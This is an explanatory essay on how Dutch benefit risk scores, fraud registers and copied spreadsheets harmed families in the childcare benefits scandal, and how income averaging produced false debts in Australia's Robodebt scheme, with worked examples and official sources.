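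The pattern is clearest in the 100 childcare files where the model selected a parent and the benefit was then stopped. In 88 of them the parent had not replied in full, and 6 of those 88 had received a reminder. The ministry also admits that Toeslagen sometimes lost documents or failed to record them, then cut the benefit as though the parent had sent nothing. A family could therefore lose its benefit without anyone finding out whether it was entitled to the money.

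### The all-or-nothing rule

Childcare benefit never covers the full bill, and parents have to pay the rest, known as their own contribution. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 8 December 2021, a second letter on the model, Toeslagen treated the whole application as unjustified if a reviewer found that a parent had left a small part of this contribution unpaid or that some information was missing. It then stopped the benefit, reclaimed it or both. Toeslagen applied the law this strictly until October 2019.

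Parents had to pay a contribution so that they would have a reason to object if a childcare agency billed for hours it never provided. Some agencies undermined this by secretly returning the contribution to parents as a "gift". But under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who fell 50 euros short faced the same penalty as one who paid nothing.

Many reviews ended less drastically. Dienst Toeslagen reports that reviewers cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the model's cases and that the average childcare clawback was 45%.

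### Intent or gross negligence

Parents with a debt to Toeslagen automatically got a standard repayment plan of 24 equal monthly instalments. Those who could not afford it could ask for a personal plan based on their income and expenses. Toeslagen refused a personal plan if it blamed the debt on *opzet of grove schuld*, "intent or gross negligence". In some cases it also refused to cooperate when a parent tried to settle debts with all creditors at once. Some families ended up below the subsistence level.

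A 2014 rule in the official gazette defined gross negligence as blame bordering on intent and required Toeslagen to prove it (Staatscourant, 2014). Toeslagen staff worked with a looser definition. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Richtlijnen verwijtbaarheid kinderopvangtoeslag* (2015) said that its guidelines were not fixed standards and that every case needed proper investigation, but also that a parent who had not answered a request for information was to blame, and that a parent who had paid no contribution almost always was.

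In one case described in the same guidelines, Toeslagen had given a mother the label and reclaimed her entire advance because she worked too few hours for the childcare she claimed. She had already sent proof that she was a full-time student, and it turned out that Toeslagen had paid her too little.

By 2017 some of the guidelines had become numbers. Belastingdienst/Toeslagen's *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017) set the following limits, above which the label applied:

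| Difference between what the parent reported and what Toeslagen found | Limit |
|---|---|
| Income, in a single year | 10,000 euros or more |
| Income, over several years | 5,000 euros or more |
| Hours of care, for parents using 120 to 230 hours a month | more than 40 hours, for at least three months |
| Hours of care, for parents using 120 hours or less | more than 20 hours, for at least three months |

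Staff were to decide without asking the parent for information. The instruction also treated "gross carelessness" as intent, although the 2014 rule had counted it as gross negligence. The standard paragraph for parents who had paid no contribution used the phrase "gross carelessness", so staff who followed the instruction would record these parents as having acted deliberately and add them to a register of suspected fraud.

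Neither document names an amount of debt that proves blame, but in practice the amount mattered in two ways. First, it determined whose conduct officials examined. Until 2017 they looked for intent or gross negligence when the debt was above 1,500 euros. They then raised the limit to 10,000 euros to save work, and allowed personal plans below it. Second, Dienst Toeslagen acknowledges that in some periods a debt above a certain amount was enough for it to label a parent. Government auditors examined these limits in *Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021).

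This would help explain why the label was so much more common in childcare benefit, where debts are larger. Of the model's 26,054 selections for childcare benefit, 3,085 (12%) ended with the label, compared with under 1% for rent benefit. In a letter of November 2020, the Ministerie van Financiën accepted that Toeslagen had often given the label to parents who should not be regarded as fraudsters.

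### One family's debt

In an invented example, a single mother's daughter spends 150 hours a month in daycare at 7 euros an hour. The bill is 1,050 euros a month, or 12,600 euros a year. The benefit covers 90% of it, or 11,340 euros a year, and the mother has to pay the remaining 1,260 euros, or 105 euros a month. Money is tight and she pays only 80 euros a month, so by the end of the year she is 300 euros short.

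Under a proportional rule, Toeslagen would pay 90% of the costs she can show. The benefit and her own payments total 12,300 euros, and 90% of that is 11,070 euros, so she has received 270 euros too much.

| | Proportional rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit she keeps | 11,070 euros | nothing |
| Debt | 270 euros | 11,340 euros |
| Monthly instalment on the standard plan | 20 euros (the minimum) | 472.50 euros |
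| Debt above the 10,000-euro limit | no | yes |

The all-or-nothing rule makes her debt 42 times as large. She can't afford 472.50 euros a month, so she asks for a personal payment plan. If officials decided she could spare 60 euros a month for two years, she would pay 1,440 euros, and Toeslagen would usually give up the remaining 9,900. But her debt is above 10,000 euros, so they first check whether she was to blame. If they decide she was, she has to pay the full 472.50 euros a month whatever her income.

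If she had owed 270 euros, nobody would have looked for intent or gross negligence, even under the older limit of 1,500 euros. The all-or-nothing rule created the large debt, and officials then treated its size as a reason to suspect her.

### How much harm the model caused

The mother in the example is fairly typical of the people whom the model selected. In *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, officials compared them with everyone who received childcare benefit:

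| Averages for 2015 to 2019 | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's yearly income | 14,948 euros | 38,485 euros |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

Officials say this is partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest clawbacks. But the model predicted how likely an application was to contain an error, not the size of an overpayment, which weakens that explanation.

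Amnesty International's *Xenofobe machines* (2021) centres its criticism on the model. Amnesty argues that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to ethnic profiling, and that the burden fell hardest on poorer people, many of them from ethnic minorities. It says Toeslagen stopped the benefits of people the model selected and made them prove their entitlement without telling them what was wrong. Toeslagen also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could. Amnesty says explicitly that it does not attribute all the harm in the scandal to these discriminatory practices.

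The 2024 file study examined whether reviewers had treated the model's cases more harshly than others. For childcare benefit, the researchers compared 600 files the model had selected with 600 that a separate check had selected only because the benefit was large.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Toeslagen asked for proof | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
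| Parent did not reply in full | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 |
| Toeslagen sent those parents a reminder | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Toeslagen phoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Reviewer flagged the parent for checks on every later change | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The state later recognised the parent as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row leaves out 100 files from each column that the researchers had chosen because the parent was a recognised victim. The two columns are similar. Parents selected by the model got more reminders and phone calls, but also more flags for future checks. Dienst Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign that parents were treated more harshly after the model selected them.

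The study cannot show whether the model's cases lost their benefits more often, because the researchers drew equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as a stopped benefit or an unchanged one. They also did not judge whether any decision was right. A similar comparison for rent benefit failed because Toeslagen had asked for proof in only 12 of the 600 comparison files. The two professors who supervised the work added that Toeslagen may have been needlessly harsh to every group.

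Amnesty's criticism mostly concerns selection, whereas the 2024 study concerns treatment after selection, so both could be right. The evidence suggests that the model strongly influenced who went through a harsh process but had little influence on how harsh it was. A higher chance of selection still harmed non-Dutch single mothers, because a review could be ruinous.

The model's reach was also limited. Its 26,000 childcare reviews averaged about 4,300 a year, fewer than one for every hundred households on the benefit. Toeslagen used it only for advance payments, and other checks produced debts for years that had already ended. Of the more than 80,000 people whom the model selected for either benefit, about 5,500 are recognised victims, and some of them may be victims because of a different check. Since the scandal involved tens of thousands of parents, most of them probably came to Toeslagen's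 attention in some other way.

### Investigations of whole childcare agencies

The tax authority also investigated childcare agencies. In 2013 it set up a team called CAF (Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators) to find people who organised benefit fraud for others. The team's investigations usually began with a tip from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax authority. A tip might concern a childminder whose recorded hours did not add up, or several applicants who had logged in from the same internet address within a short time.

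Officials then listed the parents who used the agency, and Toeslagen could manually review all of them. *CAF 11*, an internal note on the best-known of these cases, explains that the team passed its findings to Toeslagen, which decided what to do next. In that case Toeslagen stopped parents' benefits before investigating them. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Toeslagen's approach was disproportionately harsh.

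An investigation of this kind doesn't need a risk score, because a suspicion about the agency was enough to bring in every parent who used it, including those who had paid their bills and kept their receipts. In a letter in December 2021, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the CAF approach had not used the model. That was not entirely accurate. The data protection authority had already found that officials occasionally looked up the scores of parents in these investigations. Four months later, the ministry's own analysis reported that Toeslagen had added scores to the assessments of a screening team that helped to start the investigations. Even so, there is no sign that any investigation depended on a score.

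Officials also used nationality in these investigations without the model. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, they searched databases to see whether applications from people of particular nationalities were rising, and in two investigations they requested data on every applicant with a certain nationality. The authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory as well. Removing the nationality indicator from the model did not affect these searches.

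### What an accurate model would have changed

If Toeslagen had used a model that selected only applications with a real error, the 30% to 40% of selected applicants whose benefit the reviewers did not cut would have avoided the letters and the delay. Some of these people had asked for too little, and Toeslagen raised the benefit in about 8% of risk-based checks. Non-Dutch parents with correct applications would also have avoided the checks.

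A perfect model would not have helped the mother who was 300 euros short. Her application did contain an error, so the model would have selected her, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have left her with a debt of 11,340 euros. A more accurate model could even have done more damage. With the same number of reviewers, it would have sent them more families with real but small errors, and any of those errors could cost a family its whole benefit.

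The missing reminders, lost documents and quick accusations of gross negligence would also have harmed families, because they all came after selection. The agency investigations would have gone ahead as before.

The model's accuracy is also hard to define. The share of cases in which reviewers cut or stopped the benefit, 60% to 70%, is a poor measure because it includes parents who failed to answer a letter and parents with trivial shortfalls. The model learned from these reviewers' decisions, so a model that predicted them perfectly would have found the people Toeslagen would penalise, some of whom were entitled to their benefit.

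If Toeslagen had instead kept the flawed model and adopted a proportional rule, the model would still have discriminated, and poor single parents would still have faced more paperwork and longer waits. But a parent with a small shortfall would have owed a small amount. The ministry says the early checks on applications were meant to prevent large debts, and under a proportional rule they might well have done so. A reviewer could have phoned the mother in the first month and told her she was 25 euros short.

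### How law, administration and politics combined

Parliament investigated the affair twice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which established what had happened to the parents but left open how it could have happened. A second committee, the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, took up that question. It held 40 public hearings, looked at social security as a whole, and published *Blind voor mens en recht* in 2024.

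Its explanation begins with the law governing these benefits, which took effect in 2005, eight years before the model. The law made recipients responsible for supplying complicated information correctly, although mistakes were likely and the repayments could be very large. Later laws raised the fines and blurred the difference between a mistake and deliberate fraud. The people who depended most on the benefits therefore faced the greatest risk.

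Budget cuts then made the administration harsher. The government expected agencies to do their work with less money and justified extra checks with business cases, which estimated how much the checks would save. The committee concluded that this encouraged agencies to look for fraud even where there was none. Toeslagen's plan for stricter checks, *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen*, proposed to track how much money the measures stopped from being paid out and how often a check found something. When a check showed that a parent should have received more, Toeslagen did not subtract the increase from the savings it reported.

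Politicians and journalists added pressure. After the Bulgarian case, members of parliament demanded a tougher approach. In 2013 the government presented the risk model as one of its measures against organised benefit fraud, although Toeslagen had designed it to find mistakes. The committee found that officials using the model confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. The committee also criticised them for using indicators without statistical relevance, failing to correct for bias and passing unlawfully processed scores to others. The administrative courts could have stopped the strict reading of the law, but they failed to protect the parents.

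The committee's account explains well why the scandal was so severe. The law made large debts possible, the administration had reasons to pursue them, and few people in politics wanted to appear soft on fraud. The account is less helpful for working out which single change would have prevented the most harm, because it holds every branch of the state responsible. The family's debt suggests that, at least for parents with small shortfalls, ending the all-or-nothing rule would have helped far more than any improvement to the model.

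## Scores and lists that are copied and kept in use

Reviewers at Toeslagen worked with the risk model's scores, and their colleagues used them to choose addresses for joint investigations with municipalities, to assess childcare agencies and to decide where a temporary help desk would be most useful. Nobody kept a full record of who had the scores. An institution in that position can correct a score at its source but not the copies, because it doesn't know where they are.

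### Undeclared consumers

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. As the paper describes it, a model writes its predictions to a file that others can open, and an engineer on another team, working to a deadline, uses them because they are the most convenient signal available. Any later change to the model also affects the other team's system, often in ways that nobody planned, so every change becomes riskier, even an improvement. Undeclared consumers are also hard to find unless the model's owners restricted access from the start.

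A program that reads the model's latest output will receive a correction, even if the sudden change disrupts it. In government offices, the undeclared consumer of the output is often a person with a spreadsheet, which keeps the scores from the day it was made and isn't updated when the model is corrected.

### One flag in three systems

In the earlier example, the invented benefits office wrongly scored the school cook at 72 and flagged her as high risk. In February, the housing department receives the office's monthly list of flagged claimants and pastes it into its own spreadsheet under the heading "problem tenants". In March, the agency collecting the cook's debt asks the housing department for that spreadsheet and feeds it into a model that selects which debtors may pay in instalments. The model rejects her. In June, the benefits office runs old claims through its corrected model, lowers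 her score to 35 and deletes the flag.

| | January | February | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | 72, high risk | 72, high risk | 72, high risk | 35, no flag |
| Housing department | no entry | problem tenant | problem tenant | problem tenant |
| Collection agency | no entry | no entry | no instalments | no instalments |

The housing department's copy stays wrong because the benefits office's monthly list includes only people it currently flags. The cook's name is missing from the June list, but the department uses the list only to add names. The benefits office could fix this by also sending a list of withdrawn flags. That wouldn't help with the collection agency, which the office doesn't know about. Even a search of the agency's files for the office's scores would find nothing, since the files contain only a "yes" under "problem tenant". The agency would have to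 delete the "yes" and then run its own model again.

The error can also return to the office that corrected it. If a caseworker at the benefits office later asks the housing department about the cook, she will hear that the cook is a problem tenant. That judgment comes from the benefits office's own mistake, but it sounds like a second opinion, so the caseworker may well restore the flag.

With a live connection, the housing department would look up the flag in the office's database whenever it used the flag. It would get the June correction the same day, but it would also get any new errors just as quickly.

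### Correction cascades

A live connection causes a different problem if the second system has adapted to the error. Suppose the housing department wants to know which tenants are likely to fall behind with their rent. This is close to what the benefits office predicts, so the department trains a small model that takes the office's score and adjusts it. In past cases, tenants whose employers file wages quarterly paid more reliably than their scores predicted, so the model learns to subtract 30 points from their scores.

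One of the cook's colleagues really is in difficulty. The office's faulty model gives him 95, the housing model lowers this to 65, and the department, which acts on scores of 60 or more, sends a debt adviser. Then the office repairs its model, which now gives him a reasonable 65. The housing model still takes off 30 points, leaving 35, so the department does not send an adviser.

Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade. They warn that it can end in an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They advise either giving the first model the information it needs to handle both tasks or building a separate model for the second, despite the extra work.

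The paper describes a common stopgap for inputs that may change without warning, which is to keep a frozen copy of the old version until someone has checked the new one. A frozen copy would have kept the debt adviser coming, but it would also have kept in use a score that the office knew was wrong. The paper notes that frozen versions also go stale and cost money to maintain.

### Who else used the benefits risk scores

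In 2022 the Dutch government promised parliament an outside investigation into the wider use of the childcare and rent benefit scores. The result was PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023). The consultants read about 2,300 documents and interviewed 56 officials. They traced where the scores went from the model, and also asked departments that might have wanted the scores what data they used.

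Toeslagen's screening team used the scores in some of its "quick scans", the summaries it prepared when it suspected organised fraud. Of the 79 quick scans that Toeslagen could supply, 41 drew on the scores of the people involved, more than 9,000 in all. In three of them, the scores contributed to the decision to investigate. In another case, the scores were the reason given in the written order to investigate. Officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. A few of the investigations into suspected organisers therefore depended partly on the model, although most apparently did not.

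Toeslagen also used scores in neighbourhood projects, in which it investigated addresses with municipalities and other agencies. It took part in 73 projects and used scores to help pick addresses in 10 of them. In those 10 it put forward 561 addresses, 56 of them only because of a high score. Its partners never saw the scores, only a reason such as "childcare benefit risk". This kept the scores private, but a municipality with that phrase in its files could hardly have known that the suspicion came from a model.

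The scores may have been somewhat useful here. Of the 107 addresses that Toeslagen chose at least partly by score, 11 led to a change in someone's benefit, compared with 31 of the other 454. But the numbers are small, and PwC could not rule out other causes for the changes.

Toeslagen tried other uses and dropped them. It considered approving low-scoring applications without further checks, but proving that low scores were reliable took too much sampling. It also calculated risk scores for childcare centres, partly from the scores of the parents who used them. An inflated score for one parent could have made the centre and its other customers look suspicious. The screening team used the centres' scores a few times, apparently without starting an investigation.

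Before the risk model calculated any scores, a program cleaned the raw data, for instance by turning birth dates into ages. Toeslagen also used the cleaned data for several other selection rules and, from 2018 to 2020, for a model that predicted who would have trouble repaying, so that staff could offer help. A mistake in the cleaning could have affected all of these, and retraining the risk model would not have fixed any of them.

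PwC found no sign that the rest of the tax authority used the scores systematically. Other departments built their selection models from source data because Toeslagen's scores covered a different group of people. The officials PwC interviewed said Toeslagen's data team also refused requests from outside.

But the same team usually granted requests from colleagues within Toeslagen, and it kept no list of these requests. PwC did not search individual mailboxes, where copies may remain, and concluded that it could not establish how widely the scores had spread. The final reports on the three investigations that began partly because of quick-scan scores don't record how many people had a benefit changed or stopped, and government auditors had given different numbers for the people involved. PwC also could not confirm the government's statement to parliament that the model had helped to select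 childminding agencies for one project.

### The fraud register

The tax authority also used a fraud register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), from November 2013 to February 2020. FSV was a database, not a model, but it stored the output of selection models alongside anonymous tips, police reports and other agencies' requests for information. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), it held 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, including children and victims of fraud.

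On the first day, 160 officials had access to the register. By May 2019 more than 5,000 did, because the tax authority treated it as standard software for inspection staff. About 3,700 of them did not need it. Counter staff could see only whether a person was in the register, so a proven fraudster looked the same as someone whose jealous neighbour had sent in a tip.

The department for private taxpayers uploaded to the register, in bulk, tax returns that its selection rules had picked out. It ticked the box marked "fraud" for all of them, although nobody had established fraud. One official explained that about 80% of these returns needed correcting, and that staff had assumed nothing would be done with the tick. The department stopped adding such entries in early 2018 because it had no use for them. But officials elsewhere sometimes automatically refused people a personal repayment plan or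 a debt settlement because they were in the register. The staff who filled the register did not know what others were doing with it.

Entries often remained after the suspicion behind them had ended. Two of the three main departments generally did not record the outcome of an investigation, so people they had cleared stayed in the register as suspects. The delete function only moved an entry to a part of the database that users could not see. Most of the people listed did not know they were in the register, so they could not ask for a correction.

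The register could also make one suspicion look like several. When an official entered a new tip, the program showed how often the person already appeared. According to an internal assessment, one tip meant little but two might justify an investigation. That reasoning holds only if the tips are independent, but duplication was among the most common reasons staff gave for removing entries.

The register and the benefits risk model were similarly connected. Toeslagen used the register when it first filled the model with data in 2013. Later, if a reviewer suspected deliberate fraud after a high score, the fraud team could add the applicant to the register. PwC describes two investigations in which officials selected people who met at least two criteria from a list that included a high risk score and an entry in the register. Someone whose high score had led to an entry could meet both criteria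 because of a single prediction.

### After the register was switched off

In April 2018 an internal check found privacy problems with the register. In May 2019 the tax authority tried to cut the number of users to about 1,300 by changing the register's internal web address and giving the new one only to the smaller group. It did not withdraw the old permissions, so any of the 5,000 people who held them could still get in if they learned or guessed the new address, which differed from the old one by a single "2".

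On 27 February 2020, after questions from journalists, the tax authority switched the register off. The same day it deleted all entries from before 2014, which were 52% of the total. Neither step affected the copies staff had already exported. An export to Excel included every field and could hold 20,000 to 30,000 entries. In the register's last year, staff used the export function 3.4 times per working day on average, or roughly 850 times in all.

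One office circulated a monthly overview of new entries. An official exported all of Toeslagen's entries from 2016 to 2020 for an analyst who had no access to the register. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the logs recorded who made an export and how long it took in milliseconds, but not which entries it contained.

Officials therefore had to search for the copies. *Onderzoek Gegevensdeling met Derden* (PwC, 2022) notes that information from the register had reached third parties. The Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Blue Horizon* (2023) describes a follow-up search, for which the government asked the tax authority to analyse 79 shared mailboxes. The register listed about 270,000 people, according to *Eindverslag MM1 & MM2* (2023). Parliament also wanted all of them to learn why they were listed and whether the tax authority had passed on their data, but officials could no longer find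 the reason for many of them. About 100,000 entries came from older programs, and their origin was lost in the transfer. Some newer entries gave the source only as "other".

The regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister 3.7 million euros in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022). According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the fine included 750,000 euros for inaccurate data and 250,000 for keeping data too long.

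### Spreadsheets from the Risk Analysis Model

Despite its name, the tax authority's Risk Analysis Model (RAM) was largely a search tool. It combined many kinds of data so that staff could compile lists of people, which they saved as spreadsheets. The finance ministry's January 2026 report to parliament, *Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij de Belastingdienst* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), covers some of the surviving lists. Staff had selected people by nationality for 14 of these lists and by postcode for 51.

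Ten of the nationality lists covered people with a link to Bulgaria. They date from 14 May 2013, the day parliament debated the Bulgarian fraud. Staff made two lists of Romanians for a police investigation, and two lists of Afghans and Albanians apparently to test the software. The 14 nationality lists contained 57,304 people in total, and the postcode lists about 1.12 million.

Officials investigated whether the lists had cost anyone money. They took people whose income tax return the authority had changed and looked in each file for an ordinary reason to examine the return, such as an unusually large deduction. For the nationality lists, they found one in all but 13 of 3,751 cases. For the postcode lists, they sampled 467 people from the 20 lists most likely to involve unequal treatment. Every changed return in the sample had an ordinary explanation. The ministry concluded that financial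 harm was unlikely, though it could not be certain, and saw no grounds for compensation.

This method would probably have revealed whether officials had picked large numbers of returns purely from these lists, but it is less likely to detect subtler uses. For example, if many returns contain a large deduction and the authority examines only some of them, an official could use a list to choose which to examine and still record an ordinary reason in the file.

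The evidence on benefits is also inconclusive. People on the Bulgarian lists had lost benefits or been put on a watch list more often than other recipients. The ministry suggests that general measures against the Bulgarian fraud may explain this, and it found no sign that Toeslagen's staff had used the lists.

The data protection authority, whose comments appear in the letter, considered the investigation too narrow. The lists represented less than 0.25% of the selections staff had made in RAM, and as far as anyone knew, the other files no longer existed by the time of the investigation. The authority also objected that officials had looked only for financial harm. Putting people on a list or asking them extra questions because of their origin is also discrimination if nothing justifies it.

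The Ministerie van Financiën replied that poor archives made a wider study impossible and that other effects would be hard to investigate or correct. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection about discrimination. Nobody had written down in advance why the lists needed to use nationality, so the ministry could no longer show it had a good reason.

By January 2026, a nearly finished search of the tax authority's shared drives had found about 5,900 more RAM spreadsheets, more than eighty times as many as the ministry had studied. Officials still had to search staff's personal drives and the systems of the customs and fiscal investigation services, and expected to finish that spring. The ministry had not yet decided whether to search Toeslagen's network.

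Members of parliament had suggested looking for traces of corrupted data to find copies outside the tax authority, presumably because a file with the same unusual mistakes as RAM would probably have come from it. The tax authority instead wrote to ten partnerships and asked them to search their own files, and one of them found a spreadsheet.

When officials find a RAM spreadsheet, they store it in a closed archive before removing the original. Deleting it outright would also stop people from using it, but would destroy the evidence of who was on it. The data protection authority could analyse the deleted half of FSV only because the tax authority had kept a backup.

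## Budgets and staffing that depended on the system: Robodebt

Dutch officials treat their leftover spreadsheets as a problem to clear up, but in late 2014 Australian officials expected to save close to a billion dollars by using their own large stock of unused data.

The data came from a routine check on people receiving income support. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's income. Employers told the tax office what they had paid each worker, often as a single total for the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two sets of figures to find people who might have reported too little.

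### From manual reviews to automatic debts

A discrepancy used to be only a reason to look at someone's file. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), in about 20,000 cases a year a compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. Officers spread a year's earnings evenly over the fortnights only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

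Most discrepancies never got this far. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, quotes an internal email from November 2014 on the shortage of staff. The latest tax data had flagged 260,000 people, and the department could review about 30,000 of them that year. Officials had also counted 866,857 matches from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 that nobody had worked on, which alone would have taken about 29 years to review at 30,000 a year.

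The department should no longer have had some of this data. A summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, explains that a 2004 protocol required Human Services to destroy old matches. It had stored them instead. Officials now proposed to review all 866,857 in four years, which meant changing the process in the five ways that the Royal Commission identifies:

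| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income figure from the tax office | a reason to start a review | enough to raise a debt |
| Who had to find the evidence | compliance officers | recipients |
| Averaging | in limited circumstances | automatic if the recipient gave no acceptable alternative |
| Handling | by an officer | online, with as little staff involvement as possible |
| Period | one year at a time | several years, going back about five |

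Recipients were badly placed to take over the officers' job of getting pay records. An officer could use legal powers to get them from an employer, while a former waitress had to ask her old boss, who might have gone out of business or parted with her on bad terms. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier. Anyone who couldn't disprove a debt could get a 10% penalty on top of it.

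### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose the waitress works for the first half of the year and earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She claims no benefit during that time. Then the restaurant closes, and she spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit, earning nothing and correctly reporting no income. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 that year.

The system divides the waitress's A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Under a simplified income test, a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. An income of A$500 would reduce her benefit by A$200, so the system calculates that she was overpaid by that amount in each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. With the penalty, she gets a bill for A$2,860, although she owes nothing.

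The waitress and her employer both reported the right amounts, and the system got only the timing wrong. If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have spread the A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers could give the whole financial year as the period of employment.

Replying to the letter might not have spared her the debt. The website showed recipients the employer's name, the period and the amount, and asked whether these were correct. Someone who had earned A$13,000 that year could honestly say yes. The system then averaged the amount over the period and raised the debt, without having warned them that it would.

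Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, and it can also understate a debt. Each person in the table below earns A$13,000 in a year. The first two are on benefit all year and hide their earnings, and the third is the waitress.

| Earnings | Fortnights on benefit | True debt | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$500 in every fortnight | 26 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| A$1,000 in 13 fortnights | 26 | A$5,850 | A$5,200 |
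| A$1,000 in 13 fortnights | the 13 without work | A$0 | A$2,600 |

Human Services had evidence of the problem before the government adopted the scheme. In a 2014 analysis, officials compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed. A planning document from December 2014, cited by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, recorded that averaging increased debts by 13%, so the government would have recovered less money if it had calculated them more accurately.

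### Savings promised before the system existed

When an Australian department wants to spend money on something new, it usually has to offer a matching saving, called an offset. In November 2014, a senior manager at Human Services suggested keeping the plan available for this purpose, since it would probably save close to A$1 billion over four years. By January 2015 the estimate was A$1.2 billion. Before anyone had built or tested the system, a draft briefing for ministers said that the savings "would more than off-set the cost of all other proposals" in the document.

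The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging would require a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 no longer mentioned averaging, but it still promised 866,857 reviews and savings of A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission found it not credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the method was fundamentally different, partly because these figures had barely changed. The promised savings come to about A$1,270 per review, including reviews that would find no debt.

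The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that the same senior manager had engaged in corrupt conduct by telling Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging. The commission lists among the causes a rushed timetable and a deputy secretary who pressed staff to keep to the early cost predictions despite clear concerns. The ministers who approved the plan had little time to notice anything wrong. The plan was one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio alone, and their committee met for four to six hours at a time for weeks before the budget.

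The May 2015 budget included the scheme in a package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the income reviews. The estimate was weak even without the problems with averaging. It treated old discrepancies as uncollected debts, although many had innocent explanations. Officers had also already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files for each year, and those files had probably yielded most of the money.

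The department tried the process on 2,600 people in mid-2015, with staff doing the work that the website would later do. About 60% did not respond, far more than the budget estimate assumed. The system averaged the income of anyone who didn't respond, so most people would probably get averaged debts. Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

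The government then extended the scheme twice. The 2015 mid-year budget update added the financial years 2013–14 and 2014–15, and the December 2016 update added the three years up to 2017–18. The last of these would not begin until July 2017, so the government was counting on recovering overpayments it had not yet made.

According to the summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the savings announced in December 2016 contributed significantly to the government's plan for a balanced budget. That month, the Australian media published many stories about people receiving plainly wrong debts. By then, cancelling the scheme would have meant giving up expected income from eight financial years instead of three.

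### Removing staff and hiring them back

The plan to clear the backlog required more than 200,000 reviews a year, about ten times as many as before. That was affordable only if recipients did most of the work online. Human Services therefore deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters and told compliance officers to direct people to the website.

The website went into limited use in July 2016 and launched fully in September. The department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many people as its officers had once reviewed in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot, and officials had put off testing the screens with users until 2017. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It also failed to recognise some employers' names and counted the same earnings twice. Many letters went to old addresses,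 and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. On these figures, averaging was the normal way to calculate a debt, although officials kept defending it as a last resort.

In early 2017, the minister for human services introduced a manual step that staff had to complete before the system could calculate an averaged debt. The department also suspended averaging from February to August for people who had received a first letter but hadn't completed the review. It renamed the programme, and renamed it again in October 2018. The review counts below come from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

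| Name of the programme | Period | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Online Compliance Intervention | before 2017 | 220,439 |
| Employment Income Confirmation | from early 2017 | 681,292 |
| Check and Update Past Income | from October 2018 | 247,459 |

About four in five of these reviews took place after the faults had become public. The changes had some effect, as the share of letters that led to a debt fell from about 80% in the second half of 2016 to roughly 52% under the second programme. But the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts in the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20. It had managed without averaging in many cases for six months, so it could have extended the suspension, but it resumed averaging.

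The changes also cost money. Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in September 2017, told the Royal Commission that the government had to give up its plan to do nearly all reviews online because recipients needed someone to call. The department hired many people on short-term contracts, and from 2018 it also used labour-hire companies, which employ workers and rent them out. The government chose labour hire to avoid increasing the number of public servants.

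The department brought back some of the human contact it had removed to save money, but it did not restore the earlier form of review. A recipient could now speak to somebody about a letter, but if she couldn't find her payslips, the department could still average her income. Some staff who dealt with recipients told the Royal Commission that they felt poorly prepared for the work, especially when callers were in serious distress.

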